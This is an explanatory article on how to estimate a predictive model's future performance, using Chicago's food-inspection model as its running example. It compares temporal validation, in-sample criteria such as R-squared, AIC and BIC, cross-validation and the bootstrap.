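# Temporal validation of predictive models, and how it compares with in-sample measures of fit

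## What it means to estimate how a model will perform in use

A predictive model uses what is known about a case to predict something that is not yet known. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, and hospitals use them to predict which patients will soon become gravely ill. Analysts build a model from past cases with known outcomes and apply it to later cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Before anyone acts on the predictions, analysts have to estimate how good they will be, and past cases are the only evidence. Temporal validation makes this estimate by training the model only on information available before a certain date, then testing it on what came after. Other methods score the model on the same data used to build it, or on cases set aside at random. The three methods can give very different results for the same model, and analysts disagree about which to trust.

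### A city choosing which restaurants to inspect

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. Inspectors eventually visit nearly all of the establishments, so the city has to decide which to visit first. In January 2015 its health department began using a model to help set the order. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) analyzed that model in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, using the code and data that the city had published.

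The model estimates the probability that an inspector will cite a restaurant for at least one of fourteen critical violations, the kind that pose an immediate health hazard. A citation depends on the inspector as well as on the kitchen. The model uses sixteen facts about the restaurant and its surroundings, including whether the last inspection found a serious violation, how long ago that inspection was, whether the restaurant has a tobacco licence, how many burglaries happened nearby and which group of inspectors last came. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The department fitted the weights to 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, of which 14.1% had ended in a critical citation.

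Fitting a model means searching for the weights that make its predictions least wrong, as measured by a loss function. Squared loss is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. If the model gives a restaurant a 30% chance of a citation and the inspector writes one, the loss is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. If the inspector doesn't write one, the loss is 0.3², or 0.09. Log loss, also common, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The model's error is its average loss over many cases.

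A general-purpose loss may not measure what the user cares about. In *Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter for social scientists, Ghani and Schierholz imagine an agency that can inspect only 5% of possible sites and so has little use for accuracy in the other 95%. They suggest measuring what share of the top 5% contains a hazard. Chicago inspects every establishment, so it measured how quickly violations were found. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in their usual order and found critical violations at 258. Analysts then reordered the same visits by the model's scores. The inspectors had found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of the work, while the model's order would have found 178 (69%) and reached each violation about a week sooner on average.

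### One score, three jobs

People use figures like that 69% for several purposes. It describes what happened in two months of 2014. Someone might also use it to choose between this model and another, and the health department would like to treat it as a forecast of its results next year.

Using a score to describe past data is safe because a summary involves no claim about other data. Shalizi (2019) remarks in *Evaluating Statistical Models* that it is therefore hard to be wrong about a summary unless one makes a mistake. Choosing between models and forecasting how a model will perform both involve claims about other data, and they need different things from a score. Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins call these two uses model selection and model assessment.

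When choosing between models, only their order matters. A test that overstates every model's score by ten points still picks the best one, but it would badly mislead a manager deciding how many inspectors to hire. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, cite earlier work showing that comparing two models is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating a model's error. The model that scores best out of a long list is probably good but probably also somewhat lucky, so its score tends to overstate how well it will do afterwards. Shalizi notes that careful procedures reduce this effect a good deal but don't eliminate it.

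### Three kinds of error

Write $x$ for the inputs of a case, $y$ for its outcome, $\hat f$ for the fitted model and $L$ for the loss. The in-sample error is the average loss over the $n$ cases that went into the fitting:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

In-sample error is a model's error on the data used to fit it, and anyone who has that data can compute it exactly. Statisticians sometimes use the term more narrowly, as Bates and his co-authors do, to mean the expected error on new outcomes at the same input values as in the training data.

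The error on new cases from the same process, also called generalization error or out-of-sample error, is the loss to expect on a fresh case from the distribution $P$ that produced the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L\big(y,\hat f(x)\big)\big]$$

$P$ is unknown, so this quantity can only be estimated. The model's optimism is this quantity minus the in-sample error.

Deployed performance is how well the model does on the cases it is used for. In the formula, $P$ is replaced by another distribution $Q$, which describes next year's restaurants and inspectors. If $Q$ equals $P$, the error on new cases and the error in use are equal. Much of the argument about validation is about whether these two errors are close.

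In-sample error tends to be lower than the true error because of how models are fitted. Shalizi writes it as the true error plus a random term that depends on the particular sample. Fitting picks the weights that minimize the sum of the two, so it favours weights for which the random term happens to be low. He demonstrates this by fitting polynomials of degree 0 (a flat line) to 9 to twenty points scattered around a parabola. The in-sample error cannot rise with the degree, since every curve of one degree is also a curve of the next degree with a leading coefficient of zero. On twenty thousand new points from the same source, the parabola does best, and the wigglier curves, which had fit the original points better, do much worse. This is overfitting, in which a flexible model matches accidents of its training sample that do not recur, and so predicts new data less well. A restaurant model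 with a separate weight for every street would have the same weakness, because a few unlucky kitchens could make every restaurant on their street look bad.

### Stationary processes and drift

Shalizi's twenty thousand new points came from the same source as the first twenty. A process that behaves like this over time is stationary, meaning that the probabilities governing inputs and outcomes stay the same. Drift is a change in those probabilities, so citations can rise one month and fall the next by chance without any drift.

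It can enter in two places. The joint probability of inputs and outcome at time $t$ factors as

$$P_t(x,y)=P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)$$

where the first factor is the mix of cases and the second is the relation between inputs and outcome. A change in the mix alone usually goes by the name of covariate shift or data drift, and a change in the relation by concept drift. The usage is untidy. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) complains that writers swap the terms freely, and *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint probability. The distinction still matters in practice. A model that has the relation right can survive a new mix of cases, although its average error will move if hard cases become more common. When the relation changes, the rule itself has gone out of date.

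*CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single step, from slow incremental drift and recurrent drift, such as seasonal change. Chicago's restaurant inspections provide plausible examples of each. Kannan and colleagues found that after 2015 inspectors cited five kinds of critical violation more often than before and one kind less often. They suggest that restaurants opening and closing had changed the mix of restaurants, or that better training had made inspectors stricter, which would change the relation between predictors and outcome. Two temperature-related violations were more frequent in summer. In July 2018 the city adopted a new food code that reorganised the violations, which somewhat changed the outcome the model had been built to predict.

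### Four ways to use the past

Suppose the city has several years of inspection records. Some analysts would fit the model to all of them and judge it by an in-sample criterion such as R-squared, AIC or BIC. AIC and BIC add a penalty for complexity to offset the optimism of in-sample fit. This approach uses every record and requires fitting each candidate model only once.

In a random held-out test, the analyst withholds some records, chosen without regard to date, and scores the model on them. In cross-validation, the analyst divides the records into five or ten groups and tests on each group once, so every record is used for both training and testing. A model trained partly on visits from 2014 may then be tested on a visit from 2012.

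A later-period test evaluates a model on records that come after its training data. Chicago's own evaluation used training records that ended in April 2014 and test records from that September and October. This kind of test resembles actual use much more closely, but the result depends on a single period. A test on two autumn months, for example, cannot show how well the model performs in July.

Rolling temporal validation repeats the later-period test at successive decision dates, the dates on which the city would have scored its restaurants and acted on the scores. Ghani and Schierholz, who recommend it for most practical problems, describe choosing a date, training on everything available before it, testing on the following period (a year, say), then moving the date forward and repeating. This gives a score for each temporal cohort, so the analyst can see when a model failed. Stanford's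 *Validation beyond the random split*, a course chapter, runs such a test year by year on a model of US retail sales. The error stays low in calm years but jumps in 2008–2009 and again, much further, in 2020–2021, and a single average would have hidden both jumps.

### Where the four views part

People who prefer different methods disagree mostly about a few underlying questions, the largest being whether the process that generates the data changes over time. Most of the standard theory assumes that it does not. Gardos (2026), in *Generalization*, includes in the "supervised contract" the assumption that the rule linking inputs to outcome is the same for new cases as for old ones. If the contract holds, dates carry no information, and a random test is as reliable as a later one and makes better use of the data. Ghani and Schierholz think the assumption almost always fails in practice, and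 Shalizi warns that it is especially doubtful for models of people, because society keeps changing.

In the Stanford chapter's retail example, a random split greatly overstated how well two of three simple models could forecast. With that split, all three had an R-squared above 0.9 on the test data, where 1 is a perfect forecast. With a split at the start of 2013, two fell to about 0.4, well below a naive forecast that repeated the same month of the previous year, while the third scored 0.94. A random split can also rank models wrongly. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models on records from a ship, and two families of models swapped places in the ranking when a chronological split replaced the random one.

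Holding back data for testing has drawbacks. Records in the test set cannot help to fit the model, and a small test set gives a noisy estimate of performance; Chicago's comparison of 69% with 55% rests on 37 restaurants. Testing on a later period also withholds the newest records, which are the most relevant ones after a change. Kannan and colleagues faced this problem with the new food code, because only a year of results existed under it and inspectors visit some restaurants only every year or two. They advised the city to translate the old violation codes into the new ones, train on the longer history and keep the latest year for validation. The city could then refit the model on all the data, but the model it deployed would differ slightly from the one it had tested.

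Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team adjusts a model in response to its held-out score, the model begins to depend on the held-out data, and the score may keep improving while true performance does not. Choosing the test cases by date does not prevent this. An analyst who tried two hundred models on September and October 2014 would end up with the one that best suited those two months. The strict remedy is to use the test set once, after settling every other decision, though people disagree about how much harm reuse does in practice.

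The last question is whether decisions based on the model's predictions change the outcomes. None of the four methods handles this well, because each scores the model on records collected when nobody was acting on its predictions. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a hospital that installs an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat the flagged patients earlier, fewer of them develop sepsis, and the alarm then looks less accurate than it did in testing.

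This risk is smaller for Chicago's model because inspectors visit every restaurant whatever its score. But Kannan and colleagues point out that an inspector who notices a restaurant near the top of the list may look harder. The 69% figure also rests on the assumption that a kitchen cited on one day would have been cited on any other day of the test. Results from the years after 2015 did not settle whether the model worked. Citation rates rose in routine inspections, as they should if it did, but they also rose in inspections prompted by complaints, where earlier detection should have kept them level or lowered them. Nobody knows when inspectors would have reached each restaurant without the model, so we can't calculate how much time it saved.

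## The case for judging a model by its fit to all the data

An in-sample criterion lets the analyst use every record for fitting, and much of the case for using one comes from economists. A forecaster of inflation may have 240 quarters of data and no way to get more, so a test that holds out half of them leaves only 120 for fitting the model.

### How noise raises R-squared

R-squared compares a model's squared errors with those of a model that predicts the average outcome, $\bar y$, every time:

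$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

On its training data, a linear regression with an intercept has an R² between 0 (no better than predicting the average) and 1 (a perfect fit). Adding a predictor can't lower R², just as raising the degree of Shalizi's polynomials couldn't worsen their in-sample fit.

Even useless predictors raise R-squared. Suppose an analyst fits a regression with an intercept to 50 cases, using 20 predictors that are columns of random numbers unrelated to the outcome. Its R-squared will average 20/49, or about 0.41, and a reader might conclude that the model explains two-fifths of the variation.

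The size of the effect follows from how least squares works. Write $n$ for the number of cases and $k$ for the number of weights, including the intercept. Suppose that each outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in the $n$ cases is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and changing the $k$ weights moves the predictions around within a $k$-dimensional part of that space. Least squares therefore absorbs whatever noise lies in those $k$ directions. Each direction holds $\sigma^2$ of squared noise on average, so the expected in-sample error is

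$$\frac{(n-k)\,\sigma^2}{n}=\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Now imagine drawing new outcomes at the same inputs. The noise that the weights absorbed does not recur, so it has become an error in the predictions. It adds $k\sigma^2$ to the $n\sigma^2$ of new noise, and the expected error per case is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The optimism is the error on new outcomes minus the in-sample error, which equals $2\sigma^2k/n$. In the example, $k/n$ is 0.42, so the in-sample error is $0.58\sigma^2$ and the error on new outcomes is $1.42\sigma^2$.

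Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give a version that holds for any fitting method under squared loss:

$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\big)$$

The covariance measures how strongly each outcome influences its own prediction. For least squares the covariances add up to $k\sigma^2$, which gives the result above. That result holds even if the true relation is not linear, because fitting the wrong shape adds the same amount to both errors. For the lasso, a regression that sets some weights to exactly zero, the covariances add up to $\sigma^2$ times the expected number of non-zero weights, provided the noise is normal.

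These formulas keep the inputs fixed, as in a planned experiment. A city that scores next year's restaurants will meet new inputs as well. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that, for least squares, new inputs never make the expected error smaller. If the inputs are normally distributed and the true relation is linear, they add

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{k+1}{n-k-1}$$

In the example this is about $0.33\sigma^2$, which brings the error to $1.75\sigma^2$. Predicting the average every time would have given an error of $1.02\sigma^2$. The regression with an R-squared of 0.41 therefore has an error about 70% larger than using no predictors.

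### What adjusted R-squared, AIC and BIC estimate

Adjusted R-squared charges the model for its weights:

$$\bar R^2=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k}$$

The expected adjusted R-squared for the 20 noise predictors is exactly zero, so the adjustment removes the impression that they explain anything. But the correction amounts to estimating the error as $\sigma^2$, the variance of the noise, which is well below $1.42\sigma^2$. An adjusted R-squared of zero therefore correctly shows that the predictors are worthless, but not that using them makes predictions worse.

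AIC and BIC start from the likelihood $L$, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the outcomes that occurred. For a logistic regression such as Chicago's, $-\ln L$ is simply the log loss added up over the training cases. The two criteria are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L\qquad\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

and a lower score is better.

AIC estimates the $-2\ln L$ that the model would get on a fresh sample of the same size from the same process. In *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, Hansen (2010) explains the $2k$ in AIC using one of the simplest models, an estimate of the mean of $n$ draws from a normal distribution. The sample average fits the draws used to compute it better than the true mean does, by an average of 1 on the scale of $2\ln L$, and fits a second set of draws worse, also by an average of 1. With $k$ weights and a large sample, both averages become $k$,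 so the expected gap between old data and new is $2k$.

For Chicago the correction is tiny. Even if the model had 30 weights, the optimism in its average log loss would be 30/17,075, or less than 0.002. By comparison, giving every restaurant the same 14.1% chance of a citation has a log loss of about 0.4. As long as nobody had tried many other models first, overfitting was a small risk, and the city did not need to hold back records to guard against it.

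The noise example supports this case much less well. With normal noise, ranking regressions by AIC is the same as ranking them by in-sample error multiplied by $e^{2k/n}$. For the 21 weights, the multiplier is 2.32, which raises the error from $0.58\sigma^2$ to $1.34\sigma^2$. The average-only model scores $1.02\sigma^2$, so an analyst using AIC would rightly drop the predictors. But $1.34\sigma^2$ is still too low an estimate of error on new data, because the derivation of AIC assumes that $k$ is small relative to $n$.

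BIC instead approximates minus twice the logarithm of a model's evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that seemed plausible beforehand. The likelihood term in BIC uses only the best-fitting weights. Data from $n$ cases narrow each weight to a range proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the share of plausible weights that fit the data well shrinks by about that factor for each of the $k$ weights. This gives BIC its penalty of $-2\ln n^{-k/2} = k\ln n$. If two models seemed equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of the one with the lower BIC are afterwards roughly $e$ raised to half the difference in BIC.

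Costantini and Kunst (2018) write in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* that choosing by AIC roughly optimizes prediction, while choosing by BIC finds the correct model, if it is among the candidates, but makes slightly larger prediction errors. Each criterion amounts to a threshold for a predictor's t-statistic (its estimated weight divided by the standard error of that estimate), and the criteria differ in how readily they admit a useless predictor.

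| Criterion | Admits a predictor if its squared t-statistic exceeds | Chance of admitting one useless predictor (large-sample theory) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R-squared | 1 | 32% |
| AIC | 2 | 16% |
| BIC | $\ln n$ | 5% with 50 cases, under 1% with 1,000 |

Hansen thinks that these corrections break down when an analyst compares many models. The $2k$ is right on average, but the in-sample gain from chance varies from model to model, and the larger it is, the worse the model should do on fresh data. With 20 weights, the in-sample gain over the true weights averages 20 on the scale of $2\ln L$ and has a standard deviation of about 6. A model whose gain happened to be 32 should fall short of the true weights by 32 on fresh data, so its real optimism is 64, but AIC deducts only 40. A search through many similar models tends to select one with an unusually large gain. Hansen calls this a "knockout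 blow" to AIC when there are many candidates, and applies the same argument to BIC.

The formulas also depend on a meaningful count of weights. AIC's $2k$ assumes that the model has the right form, though the statistician Takeuchi derived a replacement for models that don't. A flexible model may have more weights than cases and reproduce every training outcome exactly, so its R-squared is 1 whether or not it predicts well. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) considers such models that predict new cases almost as well as possible. At the old inputs, such a model repeats the old noise, so its error on new outcomes there is $2\sigma^2$, twice that of an ideal model. Classical optimism concerns error at the old inputs, which for these models is a poor guide to error at new ones.

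### Links with held-out testing

For ordinary regressions, the formulas and the held-out tests are closer relatives than they look. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst predicts each case from a model fitted to all the others. For least squares this takes only one fit. Rosset and Tibshirani give the shortcut: the error on case $i$ when it is left out equals its ordinary error divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the amount by which the prediction for case $i$ moves when its own outcome moves by one unit. The $h_i$ average $k/n$. If they are all equal, the leave-one-out error is

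$$\frac{\text{in-sample error}}{(1-k/n)^2}\approx \text{in-sample error}\times\left(1+\frac{2k}{n}\right)$$

and for small $k/n$ the last factor is nearly the same as AIC's $e^{2k/n}$. The statistician Mervyn Stone proved in 1977 that the two methods are equivalent in large samples when the models are correctly specified. With 21 weights and 50 cases they still differ a good deal. Leave-one-out averages $1.78\sigma^2$, close to the true $1.75\sigma^2$, against $1.34\sigma^2$ for AIC.

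BIC has a similar link to testing in date order. Suppose the analyst predicts each observation from a model fitted only to earlier ones and adds up the squared errors to get the accumulated prediction error. After $t$ observations, uncertainty in the weights adds about $\sigma^2k/t$ to the expected squared error of the next prediction. The sum of $1/t$ over the series is roughly $\ln n$, so $k$ weights add about $\sigma^2k\ln n$ to the total, which is BIC's penalty. As Costantini and Kunst explain, Wei proved in 1992 that choosing the model with the lowest accumulated error finds the true one, if there is one, with probability approaching one as the series grows.

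If the predictions begin only halfway through the series, the same sum comes to $\ln 2$, about 0.69 per weight, however long the series is. Because this penalty doesn't grow with the data as BIC's does, the test can no longer stand in for BIC.

If the process is stable, ranking models by BIC gives much the same order as a rolling test that begins at the start of the series, and it requires fitting each model once instead of once per date.

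### Testing whether a predictor matters

A trained statistician would check the R-squared of 0.41 with the standard F-test, which compares the improvement in fit with the improvement expected from useless predictors. In the noise example the ratio of the two is about 1, as expected for noise. R-squared would have to reach about 0.57 for the 20 predictors to be significant at the 5% level.

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, defend full-sample tests. Economists often found that a variable predicted stock returns or exchange rates significantly over the full sample but not on later data, and many concluded that the full-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian reply that extra predictors raise the fit but also raise the threshold for significance, so a full-sample test of two given models protects against overfitting no less than a later-period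 test. They call a test unreliable if it finds predictability where there is none more often than its stated rate. By that standard, the two kinds of test are equally reliable in large samples. Searching through many predictors makes both kinds unreliable unless their thresholds are made stricter.

If the tests have equal false alarm rates, the choice between them depends on power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Splitting the sample loses information and so reduces power. Inoue and Kilian measured this loss by simulation. They compared a benchmark model containing only a constant with a larger model that added one predictor, which changed slowly over time, much like the ratio of dividends to share prices. They varied the strength of the true effect, and they varied the share of the data reserved for the first fit from 30% to 70%. The tests on later data included a single split and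 a rolling version that refitted the model before each prediction. The full-sample tests had higher power in every combination.

The advantage was even larger when theory predicted the direction of the effect. Standard exchange-rate models, for example, imply that a currency above its equilibrium value should fall. A one-sided t-test on the full sample can use that information, but a comparison of forecast errors ignores it. When the simulation included a search over two predictors and adjusted the thresholds for it, the one-sided test still always had more power than the out-of-sample tests. The F-test had less power than the rolling tests in some settings, and Inoue and Kilian do not recommend one over the other.

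Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, proved that a common test of two regressions' forecasts on later data is equivalent to testing a simple hypothesis about the regression weights, which conventional tests could check with greater power. In a blog post on that result, Diebold concluded that in the settings they studied, comparing models on later data loses a great deal of power and brings no extra benefit. Diebold co-invented the Diebold-Mariano test, the usual way to compare two sets of forecasts. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), he says that he and Mariano meant the test for comparing forecasts, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models.

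In one respect, Hansen's own analysis of luck favors later-period testing. A model with too many weights is at a disadvantage in a later-period test and needs a great deal of luck to win. A win there by the more complex model is therefore stronger evidence than the same win in-sample, although the test will also miss more real effects. Analysts could reasonably read this evidence differently, depending on whether they worry more about false discoveries or missed ones.

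For their proof, Inoue and Kilian assume that the models are linear and that the larger one contains the smaller. They also assume that the errors have constant variance and cannot be predicted from the past, that the inputs are stationary, and that the weights stay the same throughout. Their results are for large samples. They warn that many applications have fairly small samples, for which they suggest simulating the thresholds from the data.

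### Choosing a model to forecast with

Inoue and Kilian distinguish whether a predictor matters from which model forecasts better. A predictor can have a real effect that is too small to improve forecasts. Estimating one more weight adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected error, so with 100 cases, including a predictor whose true effect would cut the error by only half a percent of $\sigma^2$ makes forecasts worse on average. Costantini and Kunst simulated series in which each value depended on the previous value and the previous random shock, and forecast them with a model that left out the shock. Although that model was wrong, it gave better forecasts than the model that included the shock over a sizable range of settings. The range shrank when the series grew from 50 to 100 observations, as expected, since more data make the extra weight easier to estimate.

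Inoue and Kilian (2003), in *On the selection of forecasting models* (published in a journal in 2006), compared choosing a model by criteria such as BIC on the full sample with ranking the candidates by their errors in simulated forecasting, which is a later-period or rolling test. They showed that, in a stable process and under suitable conditions, the criteria settle on the best approximating model among the candidates as the data grow, even if none is exactly right. Ranking by simulated forecasts still has some chance of choosing a model with too many weights, and the surplus weights make its forecasts worse.

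As described above, if half of a series always goes to the first fit, the expected penalty for a useless predictor stays fixed as the series gets longer. Chance also affects the predictor's test results about as much as before, so the extra data doesn't help. Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013), in *Consistent Model Selection*, simulated this with equations based on US inflation from 1957 to 2004. The smaller model predicted the change in inflation from its two previous changes, and the larger one added four past values of factory capacity use. They generated 10,000 series for each setting and counted how often each method chose the right model.

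| Method | Smaller model true, 100 observations | Smaller model true, 1,000 | Larger model true, 100 | Larger model true, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC on all the data | 99.0% | 100.0% | 66.4% | 100.0% |
| Rolling test, each fit on half the series | 74.6% | 74.3% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| Rolling test, each fit on 80% of the series | 33.9% | 37.2% | 84.8% | 99.9% |
| Rolling test, each fit on $n^{3/4}$ observations | 95.0% | 99.5% | 59.5% | 100.0% |

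When each fit used half the series, the rolling test chose the unnecessary predictors about a quarter of the time, and ten times as much data made no difference. The test's design causes this error, which nearly disappears in the last row, where the training stretch grows more slowly than the series, from about 32 observations to 178. Inoue and colleagues proved that this result holds in general for correctly specified linear models when one contains the other. At 100 observations, BIC missed the larger model a third of the time, and both rolling tests with long training stretches did better.

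It is also debatable how much surplus weights matter to a forecaster. Costantini and Kunst note that a test that holds back a fixed share of the data behaves like AIC, and that AIC's tendency to admit a few surplus weights is associated with good prediction. In a stable process, one surplus weight raises the squared prediction error by only about $\sigma^2/n$, which is 0.1% of $\sigma^2$ with 1,000 cases. The stronger argument for the full-sample criteria is that, when the process is stable, they do at least as well as holdout tests with far less computation.

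### When the relation changes

That condition often fails outside economics too. Inoue and Kilian argue that a full-sample test of predictability can still work when the relation changes. If a predictor works for part of the sample and then stops, the F-test will detect it with near certainty given enough data, as Clark and McCracken had shown earlier. A test on the later period may miss it, depending on when the change came. The exception Inoue and Kilian give, which they regard as a curiosity, is an effect that reverses sign exactly halfway through the sample and is equally strong in both halves.

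This is a good defence of the F-test as a way to learn whether a relation ever existed. It is much less reassuring for someone who has to make predictions next year, because the test would give the same result whether the relation still held or had ended long ago.

Inoue and colleagues simulated a gradual version of the reversal. The weight on one predictor rose steadily from −0.5 at the start of the series to 0.5 at the end, so its average was zero but its effect at the end was strong. BIC selected the model with the predictor in only 4.9% of series with 100 observations and 1.4% of those with 1,000. It did worse with more data because the full-sample estimate of the weight moved closer to zero. A rolling test that refitted on only the most recent $n^{2/3}$ observations selected the right model in 49% of the shorter series and all of the longer ones.

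The short training period made the difference there, and testing on later data does not by itself ensure that the training period is short. Inoue and Kilian (2003) found that when the process changes in a way the models don't account for, either method may choose a model that forecasts worse than the best one available.

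## The case for testing on randomly held-out data

AIC and BIC need a likelihood and a meaningful count of weights, and many models lack one or both. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has no obvious number of weights. AIC also cannot estimate the figure Chicago cared about, the share of critical violations that inspectors would find in the first half of their work. A held-out test avoids both problems because it requires only a procedure that turns training data into predictions and a way to score those predictions on cases left out of the training data.

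### Splits, folds and bootstrap samples

The score from a single random split depends on which cases are in the test set. K-fold cross-validation gives a more stable estimate by testing on every case in turn.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the cases into ten groups, runs the whole model-building procedure, including any choice of inputs or settings, on nine of them, and scores the resulting model on the tenth. After ten rounds, each holding out a different group, the estimate is the average loss over all the cases. The analyst then fits the final model to all the data. Because each of the ten models was fitted to only 90% of the data, the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic.

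Ten-fold cross-validation on Chicago's 17,075 training inspections would test the model on about 2,400 critical citations, compared with 258 in the city's own test on two autumn months. If citations were independent draws, a share like the model's 69% would have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points in the city's test and 0.9 in cross-validation. The real gain in precision is somewhat smaller because the ten models share most of their training data. Cross-validation would also test the model on inspections from every month of the year.

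The bootstrap estimates optimism by experiment, where AIC derives it from theory:

1. Fit the model to all $n$ cases and compute its in-sample error.
2. Draw $n$ cases at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on this sample, then compute the new model's error on the sample and on the original data. The second error minus the first is one estimate of the optimism.
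4. Do this a few hundred times, average the estimates and add the average to the in-sample error from step 1.

In the bootstrap, the original data stand in for the population, and each bootstrap sample stands in for the original data. The final model still uses every case. But a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, which makes the correction too small for very flexible models. If a model memorizes its training cases and the outcomes are coin flips, its in-sample error is zero and its true error is 50%. A model fitted to a bootstrap sample correctly predicts the 63% of cases in that sample and gets half of the others wrong, so the method gives an error of about 18%. Analysts can avoid this by scoring each case only with models fitted to samples that left it out.

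### What clinical guidance recommends

Medical data sets are often small, so researchers have strong reasons to use every case. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 papers of advice on testing and updating such models. The papers often recommend the bootstrap or cross-validation for internal validation, which checks a model on patients from the same source as its training data. Many discourage splitting one data set into training and test parts, because this leaves fewer patients for each and gives an imprecise estimate of performance.

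One rule of thumb in the guidance is to test a model on at least 100 patients who had the predicted event and 100 who did not. A hospital with 1,000 patients and 100 events would have only about 30 events in a 30% test set. Like Chicago, a hospital with enough patients to split without loss would have little overfitting to detect, at least with a simple regression.

Some of the guidance also describes temporal validation as a weak form of external validation, which checks whether a model works in a different setting. The two groups of patients are separated only by time, and one definition treats temporal validation as splitting the data by time. Domain validation, such as testing a model built on hospital patients in general practice, counts as the strongest form.

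This ranking concerns how well a model generalizes to new settings. A hospital may only want to know how its own model will perform next year, and its most recent patients closely resemble its future ones. Binuya and colleagues also describe internal validation as the minimum for any model, to be followed by external tests. The guidance therefore supports the bootstrap over a single random split, but it gives no reason to skip a test on data from a later period.

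Validation labels vary in practice. Hsu, Jhu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features*, trained and tested a model on a Taiwanese hospital's visits from 2016 to 2019, then checked it on visits from 2020 to 2022. They called the second check internal validation, although under much of the guidance it would count as temporal and therefore external.

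### How neighbouring records leak

The argument for random folds assumes that the cases are independent, and records collected over time rarely are. The trouble shows up in the algebra of squared loss. Write each outcome as $y_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the best possible prediction and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be the prediction from a model fitted without case $i$. The squared error on that case is

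$$(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2=\varepsilon_i^2+2(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)\,\varepsilon_i+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2$$

The first term is the same for every model. The last measures how far the model is from the best possible prediction, which is what the analyst wants to know. The test is fair only if the middle term averages zero. It does if the noise in case $i$ is independent of all the training cases, because the model can't then have been fitted to that noise.

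Suppose a hospital predicts its daily admissions, and an outbreak that the inputs don't capture raises them on both Tuesday and Wednesday. If Wednesday is in the training set and Tuesday is in the test set, a flexible model can learn from Wednesday that such days are busy. Its prediction for Tuesday then shifts in the same direction as Tuesday's noise, so the middle term turns negative and the measured error is too low. The same kind of covariance causes optimism on training data, but here it comes from training on a neighbouring day.

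Random folds can greatly understate the error of forecasts when nearby days are correlated. Suppose a series has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days, 0.81 between days two apart, and so on. A model predicts each day by averaging the nearest training day on either side. With ten random folds, both adjacent days are in the training set about four times out of five, and the expected squared error in those cases is 0.105. A forecast 30 days ahead can't use any later day. Copying the latest known value would give an error of about 1.9, and always predicting the series mean would give 1.

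Repeated records of one person cause the same problem. With ten random folds, if one of a patient's eight visits is in the test set, at least one other is almost certainly in the training set. A flexible model can identify the patient from a combination of age, postcode and diagnoses and base its prediction on how the other visits ended, which it can't do for new patients.

### When random folds work for a time series

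A random test can still be valid when cases depend on one another. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, studied purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own recent values. The analyst arranges the series in a table where each row has one value as its outcome and the previous few values as its inputs, then assigns the rows to folds at random. The rows overlap heavily, since the value for 10 March is the outcome in one row and an input in the next few. They showed that ordinary cross-validation is valid despite this overlap if the models have uncorrelated errors.

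The condition matters because of the middle term. If a model includes every past value that affects the next one, the inputs account for all the dependence between rows, and the noise in each row is unrelated to the noise in the others. If the model omits a past value that matters, that value's effect goes into the errors. Neighbouring rows then have similar errors, so the training rows again leak information about the test rows.

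Analysts can check for this with an R function that Caceres and Hyndman documented in *CVar*. It runs the procedure and applies a Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation among a model's errors. According to Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a guide to the function, a significant result means that the cross-validated error may be too low and that analysts should not use it. Analysts can also include more past values than they think necessary, because such overfitted models have uncorrelated errors as long as they are not badly wrong in some other way, according to *lassopack* (2019), a paper on statistical software.

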